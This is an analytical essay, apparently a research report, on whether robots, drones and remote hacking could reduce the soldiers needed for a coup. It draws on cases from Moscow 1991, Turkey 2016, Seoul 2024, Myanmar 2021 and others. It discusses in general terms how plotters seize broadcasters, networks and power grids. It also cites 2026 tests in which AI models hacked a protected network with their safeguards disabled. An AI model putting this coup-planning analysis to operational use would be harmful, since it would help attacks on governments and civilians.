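### An armoured column

This arithmetic does not apply when the approaching vehicles belong to a loyal army unit. A civilian driver stops at a barrier because driving through it would damage the car and might get him shot. A tank can push aside a bus blocking the road, and its crew have more firepower than a few soldiers at a roadblock.

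In the early hours of 21 August 1991, people in Moscow blocked Soviet infantry fighting vehicles with trolleybuses near the Russian parliament. Some vehicles rammed the barricade. The crowd surrounded one that could not get away, and three men died in the struggle. The trolleybuses slowed the column, but the crowd turned the delay into a confrontation that the army did not want to repeat.

In June 2023, the Russian mercenary group Wagner mutinied and sent a column towards Moscow. Officials blocked the motorway with lorries and had diggers tear up the surface, but the column kept moving. Russian aircraft attacked it, and Wagner shot several down. Most of the ground forces the column met did not fight. It got within about 200 kilometres of the capital, by its leader's account, and stopped after a negotiated deal.

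Machines could stop a column by force. Drones have destroyed many armoured vehicles in Ukraine, and mines need no operator once laid. But plotters who destroyed a unit loyal to the government would start a battle within their own army, and every officer who had hoped to stay out of it might feel obliged to choose a side.

### Why a weak roadblock can hold

Soldiers at a roadblock can often do all the plotters need by making the commander of a loyal column hesitate, even if they couldn't defeat the column. He may have trained with the officer in front of him, and his soldiers may have friends on the other side. If he opens fire, he may kill colleagues and start a civil war for a government that could be gone by morning, whereas waiting for clearer orders is something he can explain to whoever wins.

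Soldiers' reluctance to fire on other soldiers can also let attackers through. In the Kapp Putsch of 1920, Germany's defence minister asked his generals to stop the troops marching on Berlin, and nearly all refused. General Hans von Seeckt reportedly told him that troops do not fire on troops. At a roadblock, though, this reluctance usually helps whoever is already in position, unless the soldiers there step aside.

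If a roadblock relies on soldiers' reluctance to fire on colleagues, its success depends on the particular people involved, and soldiers do sometimes fire. During Chun Doo-hwan's mutiny in Seoul in December 1979, at least three soldiers died in clashes between South Korean units.

### A machine in the road

A robot in the road probably gives the commander much less reason to hesitate, because he can destroy it without killing a colleague, and his soldiers don't have to imagine telling parents that their child was killed.

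No one has tested this in a coup, but crises between states offer some evidence. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a planned retaliatory strike. He said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players also tended to escalate less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. Both cases involved rival states rather than soldiers of the same army, but the reason for restraint seems to carry over. A commander has less to fear from destroying a machine if its owner feels less need for revenge.

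A robot at a roadblock could hold back troops through fear rather than comradeship. A commander may stop if he believes a gun turret or drone will kill his soldiers. He may also want an excuse to wait, and the robot would be one. But a threat works only while he believes it and has no safe way around it, whereas an unarmed colleague standing in the road could stop him without threatening anyone.

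A colleague can also tell the commander that headquarters has changed its orders, or ask for ten minutes to make a phone call. An operator can say the same things through a loudspeaker, and might even know the commander personally. But the commander can't see where the operator is or whether anyone else is with him, and can end the conversation by shooting the loudspeaker.

One advantage of robots for a plotter is that they will not let an approaching column through a roadblock or join it unless their operators decide to. Soldiers at the roadblock may do either, because they are as reluctant to fire on fellow soldiers as the troops approaching them. A robot's operator still has to be willing to shoot at members of his own army. Seeing them on a screen from several kilometres away may make that easier, but the operators on the Gaza fence could see well enough to tell whether someone was carrying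 a weapon, and an operator in a coup would recognise the uniforms of his own army.

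## Controlling crowds

At a roadblock, an operator may have to decide whether to fire on soldiers. Outside a parliament or a television station, the people approaching are more likely to be unarmed civilians, possibly thousands of them.

### How police and soldiers control a crowd

Controlling a crowd means getting people to go where the authorities want them and stay out of other areas, preferably without disrupting the rest of the city. Police usually start by having officers in ordinary uniform stand where the crowd can see them and talk to the organisers. If that isn't enough, they form a line across a street, often with shields. They use barriers and parked vehicles to channel a march along a chosen route, and they normally leave a way out, because people with nowhere to go may be crushed or start to fight. Small teams go into the crowd to arrest particular people.

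Force against crowds ranges from a spoken warning through pushing, batons, water cannon, tear gas and rubber bullets to firearms. Each level gives people a reason and a chance to leave before the next.

Much of crowd control depends on treating people in the crowd differently from one another. The psychologists Clifford Stott and Stephen Reicher, who studied football crowds and protests, found that when police treat everyone as a threat, people who came peacefully begin to side with those who came to fight. An officer who lets a frightened family through the line is therefore helping to control the crowd.

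Shooting can empty a square in minutes, but the survivors may come back the next day or stop work, and a plotter who wants to govern needs them to work. A United Nations inquiry counted 189 Palestinians killed at the demonstrations along the Gaza fence in 2018, 183 of them by live ammunition. The gunfire helped keep the crowds out of Israel, but the protests continued on most Fridays until the end of 2019. Soldiers killed dozens of protesters in Tehran's Jaleh Square in September 1978. Strikes spread to Iran's oil fields that autumn, and the Shah left the country in January.

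| Function | What a machine does alone | What a distant operator does | What someone must do on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Films, compares faces with a database | Follows people, directs officers | Little |
| Warning | Plays a recorded message | Speaks through a loudspeaker | Bargains with people who won't listen to a loudspeaker |
| Holding a line | Little that a fence can't do | Watches for gaps | Pushes people back, lets some through |
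| Dispersing | Nothing shown at a protest | Drops tear gas | Moves forward so that the crowd can't return |
| Arresting | Nothing | Points out a suspect | Seizes the person and takes them away |

### Gas from the air

The first recorded use of drones to drop tear gas canisters was in Gaza, according to *The Gaza Strip and Israel* by the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations and Physicians for Human Rights. One Friday in March 2018, a reporter watched a drone release about ten canisters from 10 to 20 metres up. Ynetnews' *New drone technology drops tear gas on Gaza protesters* quotes a police spokesman who said the drone could put gas in areas that police wanted to keep protesters from reaching.

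Falling gas canisters injured a number of people. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from 10 to 20 metres lands at about 50 to 70 kilometres an hour, fast enough to injure anyone it hits on the head. Middle East Eye's *Drones over Gaza* (2018) reported injuries, panic and death from gas grenades dropped during protests that May.

In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching towards Delhi. The farmers had stopped at the Shambhu crossing, on the border with Punjab, where police had put up concrete blocks and barbed wire. Dozens of people were hurt in the first days, though nobody has separated the injuries caused by drones from those caused by gas launchers, pellets and batons. The march never reached Delhi, but the farmers camped at the crossing for 13 months. Punjab's police cleared the camp in March 2025 by sending in large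 numbers of officers, who detained the leaders and took down the tents.

Albania's police first dropped tear gas from drones in November 2026, during protests in Tirana against Prime Minister Edi Rama, according to Sula's *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation* (2026). Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve* reports that they gave no warning and asks what law allowed them to gas a crowd that included journalists and passers-by. Xinhua's *Dozens injured in violent anti-government protest in Albania* (2026) reports at least 35 people injured. Some protesters had thrown petrol bombs, and police had also used water cannon, so this figure is weak evidence of harm from the drones. A second demonstration that weekend also turned violent, and one protester was in critical condition, according to OBCT's *Protests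 in Albania, Tirana is burning* (2026).

In Gaza, Haryana and Tirana, drones let security forces drop gas beyond the front of the crowd without sending anyone there. But soldiers or police still stood in front of the crowd each time, and there is no good evidence that drones dispersed people better than launchers on the ground.

### Cameras, loudspeakers and polite robots

Drones that only watch are much more common. By February 2026, over 1,000 American public safety agencies, including fire departments, had permission to send drones to emergencies ahead of officers, according to a post in Techdirt's *surveillance drones* section. Bianet's *Turkish police deploy loudspeaker-equipped drones to disperse public drinkers* (2026) describes police in Istanbul using drones to tell people drinking in public to leave. A crowd that thinks it is saving a government is harder to move than a few drinkers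 who fear a fine.

A camera drone can create work for officers on the ground. Gashi (2026), in *Rrëzohet droni i policisë, efektivët ndërhyjnë me “mish e shpirt”*, reports that when a drone filming a protest crashed on a Tirana boulevard in October 2026, officers had to rush in to keep protesters from taking it.

Police robots on the ground mostly give advice. The manufacturer of Hangzhou's traffic robots told Reuters that 15 of them had issued more than 170,000 warnings since May 2026 and helped cut helmetless riding and stop-line violations by over 40 percent. Reuters could not verify the figures. Human officers still do the enforcing, as Popa (2026) notes in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*. Humanoid robots patrolled, watched junctions and answered questions at the city's 36,000-runner marathon in November, according to Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid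 robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*, but the runners already wanted to follow the route.

CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (2026) reports that Singapore wants humanoid robots to help with dangerous police work and prison tasks in 2028. No public account describes robots holding a line against a hostile crowd.

Machines that can kill people in a crowd already exist. In *Lethal Precision Without Accountability*, Syed, Bryant and colleagues (2026) examine Israel's use in Gaza of small quadcopters fitted with semiautomatic guns, and describe serious concerns about civilian casualties. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, Guariglia (2026) warns that American legislators have little time left to restrict such weapons at home. A plotter willing to use armed drones on a crowd would need far fewer people than a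 police line does. Whether this helped the plotter would depend on how the crowd and the army responded.

### Seventy-five minutes in Seoul

On the night President Yoon declared martial law, Lee Jae-myung livestreamed his drive to the National Assembly and asked citizens to come and help lawmakers get in. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) describes how crowds gathered at the gates, where riot police held them back, and some people chanted at the soldiers and police to withdraw. It also reports that Lee and the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik, each climbed a fence to get into the grounds.

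A small group of protesters surrounded an armoured military vehicle and refused to let it pass. Police arrived in large numbers, cleared them away and ran alongside the vehicle to keep its route open. The protesters delayed the vehicle but couldn't stop it while the police were willing to move them.

The vote that ended martial law came 75 minutes after the first helicopter landed, so the crowd and the staff inside only had to slow the soldiers down for that long.

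At the entrance, people scuffled with heavily armed soldiers. Ahn Gwi-ryeong, a spokesperson for Lee's party, grabbed a soldier's rifle and shouted, "Aren't you ashamed?" The soldier pulled it free and raised it towards her while stepping backwards. She briefly caught hold of the barrel, and he retreated. Inside, parliamentary staff piled sofas, desks and chairs against the doors. When soldiers broke in through windows, staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers.

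Some of this would have delayed machines too. A sofa against a door obstructs a robot at least as much as it does a soldier, and the police would have cleared the road for an unmanned vehicle as they did for a crewed one. But special forces could have got through the furniture faster if they had been willing to hurt the people behind it, and the soldier whose rifle Ahn grabbed could have hit her or fired.

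The clearest refusal came from Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command, whom most of the crowd never saw. He later testified that he had been ordered to bring lawmakers out of the building. He told troops who were still on their way not to cross a bridge over the Han River. Replacing those troops with robots would not have prevented his refusal if he had commanded the robots too.

GIGA (2025), a German research institute, notes that some soldiers stalled or refused, but significant parts of the deployed units obeyed unlawful orders. It credits the crowd with keeping soldiers out of the main hall, but also says that lawmakers had time to get in because the troops were sent late, and that a more competent attempt might have succeeded.

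Crowds can also act on behalf of a leader who attempts a self-coup. In January 2025 a crowd of Yoon's supporters overpowered police, stormed the court that had approved his detention, and searched for the judge who had issued the warrant.

### Tanks and crowds in Turkey

Late on 15 July 2016, Turkish soldiers seized the main airport in Istanbul, the army's headquarters in Ankara and the bridges over the Bosphorus. At about 12:30 a.m., President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on television by video call and asked people to gather in squares and airports. *Failed Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Kozak, Pavlik and Cafarella, 2016) reports that mosques and party offices repeated the call. Thousands of people went out in Istanbul, Ankara and other cities.

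At the airport, the crowd overwhelmed the soldiers and made them surrender. What happened to a person in front of a tank depended on its crew. One man lay down in front of a tank at the airport, and it stopped. Elsewhere in Istanbul, two tanks drove over another man, who survived with a badly injured arm.

The soldiers on the Bosphorus Bridge were less hesitant and fired on people walking towards them. More than 30 people died there, but others kept coming during the night. At dawn, with the coup failing elsewhere and armed police closing in, the soldiers surrendered. Civilians beat some of them and killed at least one cadet.

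By about 8 a.m. the authorities had detained at least 2,839 members of the military. The prime minister gave an early toll of at least 265 dead and 1,440 wounded. The dead included roughly 100 people the government counted as plotters.

The soldiers' reluctance to kill probably saved many lives at the airport, since they had rifles and tanks and could have killed a great many people before the crowd reached them. It saved few lives on the bridge, where the soldiers still lost. The conscripts and cadets who said they had thought they were on an exercise had little reason to kill civilians for the plot once they learned of it.

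The crowds were only part of the reason the coup failed. Kozak and colleagues stress that the plotters did not win broad support in the army. Senior officers refused to join, and the commander of the First Army, which covers Istanbul, publicly condemned the coup. If those generals had joined, the people at the airport might have faced fresh troops an hour later.

### The case that robots matter most here

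Machines are poor at handcuffing a president or searching a ministry because they lack the hands and judgement, but they don't need hands to fire gas or bullets at a crowd. Unwillingness to hurt a crowd has often stopped armed people from dispersing it. A machine has no such reluctance, and it doesn't recognise a former classmate, feel ashamed when a woman shouts at it, or change sides.

The 1989 crackdown in Beijing shows why robots that can control crowds could matter. China's leaders declared martial law in May, and crowds blocked the army's first attempt to enter the city. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters. The leaders removed him and gathered more troops, who shot their way in on the night of 3 June, about two weeks after the declaration, and killed at least several hundred people. A robot force in loyal hands might have spared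 China's leaders this delay. As leaders of an established government, they could wait that long, but plotters usually can't.

Research on protest movements also suggests that rulers who lose their soldiers' loyalty are more likely to be defeated. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Members of the security forces defected in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Sharon Nepstad, a sociologist, compared three nonviolent uprisings that succeeded with three that failed, and also found that defections were especially important.

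These figures don't show how much defection contributes to success, because soldiers are more likely to abandon a government that already seems to be losing. About half of the successful campaigns won without defections. Nonviolent campaigns also lasted about three years on average, whereas a coup may be over within hours.

*The Anti-Coup*, a guide to civilian defence by Sharp and Jenkins, provides direct evidence, largely from three failed coups, in Germany in 1920, France in 1961 and the Soviet Union in 1991. Sharp and Jenkins chose cases in which resistance worked and acknowledge that it failed in others, so the guide can't be used to estimate how often it works. They recommend that citizens talk to the plotters' soldiers, promise not to harm them, and try to persuade them to be inefficient or change sides. In Moscow in 1991, people brought food to the troops and pleaded with tank crews,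 and the crews of ten tanks outside the Russian parliament turned their turrets away from it. These methods would not work on an unmanned tank unless people could reach its operator.

Sharp and Jenkins are cautious about using crowds to protect buildings. They write that a human barricade may succeed if plotters are unsure of themselves or their troops are unwilling to kill many people, but plotters prepared to kill enough people can still take the building. Robots would weaken the protection that comes from troops' unwillingness to kill.

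### Operators and commanders can refuse

In Moscow, senior commanders stopped the planned attack on the parliament by refusing to take part. They included the head of the paratroops and the commander of the air force. Hours before the attack was due, the commander of the KGB's Alpha Group also withdrew his unit, saying, "I won't go against the people." Even if the plotters had replaced Alpha's soldiers with robots, he could still have refused to use them unless the plotters had put someone else in command.

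Military pilots, like remote operators, act far from the people they affect. They are an imperfect comparison, but their behavior doesn't show that distance consistently makes an operator more willing to attack. During the Algiers generals' revolt against President Charles de Gaulle in 1961, pilots flew two thirds of the transport planes out of Algeria so that the rebels couldn't use them to attack Paris, and others pretended that their aircraft had broken down. In 2016, however, Turkish pilots bombed their own parliament.

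A drone operator also avoids some of the pressure that a soldier faces. Unless someone finds the control room, nobody can seize his rifle or beat him if the coup fails that night. This could make him slower to surrender, but also less likely to shoot in panic.

A drone operator who would never fire a machine gun at a crowd may be willing to drop tear gas, which police use in many countries. Plotters could therefore find it easier to staff gas drones than armed ones. However, people can put up with gas and stay, as the farmers at Shambhu did.

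### A massacre in front of an undecided army

If the operators do open fire, officers elsewhere will see the videos. In Romania, soldiers and security forces killed dozens of protesters in Timișoara in December 1989. The protests still spread to the capital, and five days after the killings the army there stopped defending the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu and sided with the crowd.

Massacres have also helped leaders take or keep power. South Korean soldiers killed well over 150 people while crushing an uprising in Gwangju in May 1980, and Chun Doo-hwan became president that September. China's leaders kept power after the army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. In both countries, leaders had secured control of most of the army before the worst killing.

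These cases suggest that a massacre is most dangerous to plotters in the first hours of a coup, when many officers are still waiting to see who wins. Crowds are also most likely to get in the way during those hours. Using a robot that fires without hesitation avoids the problem of a soldier who is reluctant to shoot, but it does not make an undecided battalion more willing to join the coup. Officers may find it easier to move against machines and a small group of operators than against a regiment.

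### People who stay at home

Drones can only disperse people who have gathered. Sharp and Jenkins mainly advise people to deny the plotters legitimacy and cooperation, and they suggest emptying the streets as a possible form of resistance, alongside demonstrations. During the 1961 coup attempt in Algeria, civil servants hid documents, orders and files went missing, and soldiers stayed in their barracks, none of which the machines now used at protests could have countered.

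Strikes are a less certain defense against a coup. In 1961, ten million French workers stopped work for an hour, mainly as a signal. Sharp and Jenkins think general strikes are rarely the most useful method against a coup, because plotters first want control of the government, and a long strike can hurt the society it is meant to defend. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, hundreds of thousands of civil servants stopped work. The army killed many protesters and kept the capital, but it never gained control of the whole country, and a civil war followed.

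Chenoweth found that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the decade after 2010. One reason she gave was that movements had come to rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes and other mass non-cooperation. Drones would be most effective against street demonstrations, which, if she is right, are the kind of protest that recent movements have relied on most.

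But automation could eventually weaken strikes too. In December 2019 a strike over pensions shut most of the Paris metro, while the two driverless lines kept running. A government with enough automated trains, power stations and offices would be less vulnerable to strikes.

Automating Line 1 of the Paris metro took about five years and required platform doors and new trains. The line still needs control-room staff and an outside supply of electricity. Plotters would need similar systems working in most of a city's essential services before the coup, and they would need the remaining technicians to turn up. Office work may be easier to automate because it needs no new trains or platform doors, but the software would still need access to the payroll and the treasury's accounts. The officials who control that access could refuse to grant it, just as Germany's central bank refused to give the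 plotters money in 1920.

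## Controlling broadcasting, power and networks without occupying them

Plotters have long sent soldiers to the television station and the telephone exchange in the first hours of a coup. Software now runs much of the equipment in both, and in power grids. Plotters who could control that software remotely might not need to occupy the buildings, and they would need one fewer team of soldiers for each building they left alone.

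### What soldiers at a station achieve

Plotters want the broadcasters because a coup has to look inevitable, the political scientist Naunihal Singh told the American radio programme On the Media after Turkey's failed coup of 2016. They take over the main stations, shut down the ones they aren't using, and announce that they have already won. The announcement is usually premature, but it can come true if enough commanders believe it.

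Soldiers who occupy a broadcasting station keep other people off the air, including a president who needs to tell the country that he is free and still in charge. They also make announcements in the state's name, on the channel where people expect official news. Armed soldiers standing next to the equipment help them keep control, because they make it hard for engineers to reconnect cables and restore normal programmes.

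A hacker has a realistic chance of taking a channel off the air for a while. Convincing viewers that there is a new government is much harder from a distance. Staying on the air may be harder still, because the station's staff are free to cut the broadcast.

### Five hours at Turkey's state broadcaster

The Turkish plotters had soldiers on the spot but still achieved little of this. The fullest timeline is in the Presidency of the Republic of Turkey's *July 15 Coup Attempt in Turkey and People’s Victory* (2016), which is one side's account. It says that soldiers took the state broadcaster, TRT, at about 10 p.m., and that about an hour later the prime minister denounced them by phone on other channels.

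At 12:13 a.m. a TRT presenter, Tijen Karaş, read out the plotters' declaration. Shortly afterwards Türksat, the company that runs Turkey's communications satellites, suspended TRT's transmissions. At 12:26 President Erdoğan made his video appeal on the private channel CNN Türk. TRT returned to the air at 3 a.m. under government control. If the timeline is right, the plotters held the broadcaster for about five hours but could broadcast from it for only a few minutes.

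Other accounts blame the plotters for TRT's silence. Euronews (2016) reported that they took the channel off the air when they burst in. *Video shows putschists brought in Gülenist informatics experts to disrupt TRT broadcast* (2016), published by the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, alleged that they had brought three technology executives to TRT's Istanbul premises to cut the broadcast. Both versions could be true of different offices or different hours. The plotters seem to have thought Türksat mattered, because one of their helicopters bombed a Türksat facility near Ankara at 12:57 a.m.

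The plotters were much less successful at silencing everyone else. In messages that the presidency later published, one colonel wrote that the private television stations should be shut down, and another wanted transmissions from a group of antennas in Istanbul cut immediately. Soldiers raided CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had spoken. An employee of the newspaper next door broadcast the scene with a phone app, according to WNYC Studios. The plotters also ordered other channels to air their declaration, but the channels refused, according to SETA (2016), a Turkish think tank.

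Singh also thought the plotters used state broadcasting badly. A newsreader delivered their declaration, which named nobody. A general who appears on television is risking his life, so viewers can assume he expects to win, but they can't infer that from a frightened presenter.

The soldiers held TRT's staff at gunpoint but still needed some of them to broadcast. Karaş said the soldiers tied people's hands and took everyone to a closed room except the three to five needed for the broadcast, according to Dawn's *Turkey’s media reels after ‘nightmare’ of coup*. Once she was free, she went back on TRT and told viewers she had read the statement under threat.

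The crowd ended the occupation of TRT partly by talking. A man quoted in Daily Sabah's *Coup soldiers raided state-run broadcaster TRT, forcefully announced coup declaration* (2016) said that the soldiers opened fire, but people kept approaching and urging them to give up. Some of the soldiers burst into tears and handed over their rifles. If the plotters had hijacked TRT remotely, the crowd would have had nobody to persuade, but it wouldn't have needed to, because TRT's engineers would still have been at their desks and able to restore the broadcast.

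If the plotters had hacked CNN Türk and interrupted it for ten minutes at 12:26 a.m., they would have delayed Erdoğan's appeal, but he could have called another channel. To keep him off television, hackers would have had to take down all the large private channels for hours.

### An hour off the air in Niger

On 29 August 2026, young officers tried to overthrow General Abdourahamane Tchiani, Niger's ruler since the 2023 coup. The mutineers tried to seize the palace and the national television station, according to *Des dizaines d'arrestations parmi les soldats mutinés, retour au calme à Niamey* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report published by allAfrica.

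Ehigiator (2026) reported in *Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace* that the state channel, Télé Sahel, went off the air for just over an hour that morning and came back at about 10 a.m. It isn't clear who cut the signal. The mutineers may have done it, but the government also had a reason to if it feared they were about to broadcast.

When live transmission resumed, the station carried a statement by the defence minister, General Salifou Mody, according to AP (2026). Mody said that a group of soldiers had taken hostages at a base and fired at sensitive sites, and that loyal forces were regaining control. Tchiani had still not appeared in public a day later. The mutineers do not seem to have broadcast anything.

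The fighting decided the outcome. The presidential guard held the palace and then, with help from Russian troops and drones, stormed the airport base where the mutineers had dug in. That evening state television showed nearly a hundred prisoners, some wounded. Because the mutineers were losing on the ground, Niger is weak evidence of what a broadcast could have done for them. It does show that an hour of broadcast silence is of little use to plotters who have nobody ready to speak when it ends.

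### Ten minutes on Iranian television

Hackers got on the air in Iran on 18 January 2026 by taking over a satellite feed that carried several state television channels. They took it over at about 9:30 p.m. and held it for about 10 minutes, according to ThaiCERT's *Hacktivist Group Hijacks Iranian State TV Signal to Broadcast Protest Footage* (2026). Iran's state broadcaster uses the satellite for a number of provincial stations, according to The Record's *Iranian state TV feed reportedly hijacked to air anti-regime messages*.

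Hackers who hijacked Iranian state TV aired footage of protests and of Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah. The broadcast also appealed to the security forces not to "point your weapons at the people", according to The New Arab's *Hackers hijack Iran state TV to air exiled crown prince*. It was therefore aimed partly at the audience that coup plotters want to reach, and no soldier had to enter a studio.

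But Pahlavi was abroad and had no troops in Tehran. The authorities had already suppressed the protests in a crackdown that killed at least 3,919 people, according to the activists' count in MCAC's *Hackers target Iran state TV satellite transmission to broadcast exiled crown prince*. An officer watching the hijack could see that someone had broken into the signal, but he had no reason to conclude that anyone had taken over the state.

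Hackers could instead try to impersonate someone with real authority. In March 2022 hackers put a false surrender message on a Ukrainian television channel's news ticker, while a fake video of President Zelenskyy telling his soldiers to lay down their arms spread online. Zelenskyy posted a real video the same day, and the trick failed. Fakes have become much more convincing since then, but a leader who is free can still answer one. A fake resignation would be more useful to plotters who had already detained the president, but they need people on the spot to do that.

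### Myanmar's shutdown by order

Cutting off a whole population's phones can be easier than interrupting a television channel, because most people reach the internet through a handful of companies that are used to obeying the state.

Before dawn on 1 February 2021, as Myanmar's army arrested the elected leaders, soldiers with rifles and wire cutters went to data centres in Yangon and other cities. *A digital firewall in Myanmar built with guns and wire cutters*, a New York Times report in Deccan Herald, describes them ordering technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet. The soldiers also cut wires without knowing what they were for.

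NetBlocks (2021), which monitors internet outages, recorded disruptions in Myanmar from about 3 a.m. National connectivity fell to 75 percent of normal and then, by 8 a.m., to 50 percent. NetBlocks thought the pattern suggested a centrally issued order. The Internet Society noted that providers went down at different times and to different degrees, which suggests that the country had no single kill switch. Both could be right if one order went out and each company's staff carried it out separately, some with soldiers in the room.

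The first shutdown ended later that day, according to Freedom House's *Myanmar* (2021), and a nearly total one began on 6 February. By then the army was relying on official orders. On 5 February the communications ministry had directed every mobile operator, international gateway and internet provider to block Twitter and Instagram, according to a statement from the Norwegian-owned operator Telenor that the Internet Society quotes. Verdict reports that the ministry cited the country's Telecommunications Law, which made the new junta's order look like ordinary regulation.

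Telenor and the other foreign-owned operator, Ooredoo, complied with many such demands, including orders to cut the internet every night. The Internet Society counts 56 days on which mobile internet was restricted from 1 a.m. to 9 a.m. The army also put Signal Corps officers in charge of the government's telecommunications department.

The army needed armed soldiers at the data centres on the first morning, but after that it relied mostly on written directives. A directive reaches every operator at once, whereas the Turkish plotters had to send a separate team to each newsroom. Controlling communications may now require fewer soldiers than any other job in a coup.

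However, an order works only if the staff accept it. The companies had employees and licences in a country that the army already controlled. A colonel who has not yet taken the ministry can send the same letter, but a company lawyer may question his authority, and even an hour's delay would help the government. In a self-coup, the order would come from the office that normally issues such orders. Iran's government shut down the internet during the protests of January 2026 without seizing anything.

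A weekend blackout imposed by Myanmar's army failed to quell the protests, and huge crowds came out in cities and villages, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. The president of a local computing association told The New York Times that international bank transactions had stopped. Limiting the cuts to the night presumably spared some business activity, but it also left people free to organise during the day. By mid-March the junta had cut mobile data around the clock.

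Plotters who shut down the internet can also cut themselves off. The Turkish officers coordinated their coup in a WhatsApp group, so a general shutdown would have disrupted their chain of command. A shutdown would also disconnect any robot or drone that relied on the mobile network.

### Why a takeover leaks

Singh said that when governments monopolized broadcasting, plotters could take over one main facility in the capital. Erdoğan needed only a phone and one channel that the plotters had missed to reach the public. Foreign television reaches satellite dishes without passing through a local studio, and satellite internet terminals bypass the national operators, although few households own one. A message that the authorities block on one platform can reappear on another.

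Television still matters despite these leaks. Singh pointed out that Twitter spreads information privately, so each reader learns something without knowing who else has seen it. He thought it was still unclear whether social media could decide a coup. Erdoğan used a phone app to get onto television. Plotters who silenced the main channels but left the internet alone would still take away much of a president's ability to speak to everyone at once.

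### Turning off the lights

Hackers have caused blackouts, and engineers have usually ended them within hours. In December 2015 attackers, whom Western governments later linked to Russian military intelligence, cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. The power companies sent staff to the substations, who restored power by hand after one to six hours. The hackers controlled the software but had nobody at the substations to stop the staff. A newer grid with fewer staff and fewer manual controls might take longer to recover.

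The closest example of a power cut during a seizure of power is the blackout in Caracas during the American capture of Maduro in January 2026. President Trump attributed it to "a certain expertise we have". SecurityWeek reports that unnamed officials told The New York Times that hackers had switched off the power and could restore it within minutes. Some neighbourhoods near the base where US forces captured him had no power for up to 36 hours.

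Hacking may explain only part of that blackout. *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (Brumfield) cites videos and photographs of serious physical damage to at least three substations. Venezuela's power company named two badly damaged substations in a statement that Airwars (2026) quotes. Such damage would explain the 36 hours without power better than hacking would. US Cyber Command's contribution is still not public, as RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* stresses.

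Attacks on power grids can also fail. Britain and the European Union blamed Russia's security service for a failed attack on Poland's grid in December 2025 that could have left 500,000 people without power (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*).

A blackout cuts off people whose televisions and routers stop working, but it also gives plotters no way to address them, and broadcasters often have generators that can keep them on air. Plotters who want to look like a government may not want to begin by cutting off household power.

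### What AI changed in 2026

AI systems became much better at hacking during 2026. In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model had for the first time completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, without human help, had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

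The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing that network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. The test also simulated a company's network, not a television transmitter or a substation. But attackers are already using AI outside the laboratory. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said these attacks exploited weaknesses that were already well known.

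Software that did most of a hacker's work would help a plot mainly by making recruitment easier. Skilled hackers are rare, but with such software a few loyal people with ordinary skills might be enough.

AI probably helps less with keeping control than with taking it. Nobody was defending the AISI network while the models attacked it, whereas a television station's staff can see within seconds that the wrong person is on the screen. If an AI system kept trying to break in each time they restored the signal, the staff could disconnect equipment from the network and run it by hand. No one has publicly shown an AI system defeating engineers who do that.

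### Which buildings plotters could leave alone

| Building | What digital control could replace | How long it has lasted | Whom plotters would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television station | Interrupting programmes | About 10 minutes in Iran in 2026 | A speaker whom officers recognise, and engineers to keep the signal on |
| Network operator's data centre | Cutting off the public, if staff accept the order | Hours at first in Myanmar, then nightly for 56 days | Company managers and network staff |
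| Power control room | Causing a blackout | Up to six hours in Ukraine in 2015 | Engineers, to restore power when the plotters want it |

The data centre is the building that plotters could most plausibly leave unoccupied for weeks, if they already hold the ministry or, in a self-coup, the presidency. Plotters outside the government would probably still have to send soldiers there on the first night, as Myanmar's army did even though it controlled most of the country's weapons.

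Hijacking a television station's signal could replace occupying the station only until engineers reacted. Ten minutes might be enough to confuse loyal commanders while other teams made arrests, but a hijack would not last all night. The Turkish plotters couldn't use TRT all night either, even with soldiers in the building. They had the studio and the presenter, but the signal also depended on a satellite company that did not obey them.

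Most of the people on whom digital control depends, such as presenters, network technicians and satellite operators, are unarmed, and plotters don't have to trust them or tell them about the coup beforehand. Soldiers can force them to cooperate by standing next to them. Without soldiers in the building, plotters would have to hope that a technician who received a strange order at night carried it out without calling anyone.

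## Keeping a robot force running for days

A few hours may decide a coup, but the winners then have to stay in control for days while ministries, courts and garrisons decide whether to support them. Soldiers guarding a door for that long need food, sleep and someone to relieve them, while a robot needs electricity, repairs, reloading and a link to its operator. In Ukraine, people still provide nearly all of this support for robots.

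### Batteries and losses

Most of Ukraine's ground robots last about 24 hours at the front before the battery dies or Russian forces find and destroy them, Deccan Herald reports. Robots rarely clear a trench, and when they do, soldiers still have to go in afterwards to hold it, or at least change the batteries. The robot that guarded a road junction for about 45 days was an exception, but its crew serviced it every 48 hours.

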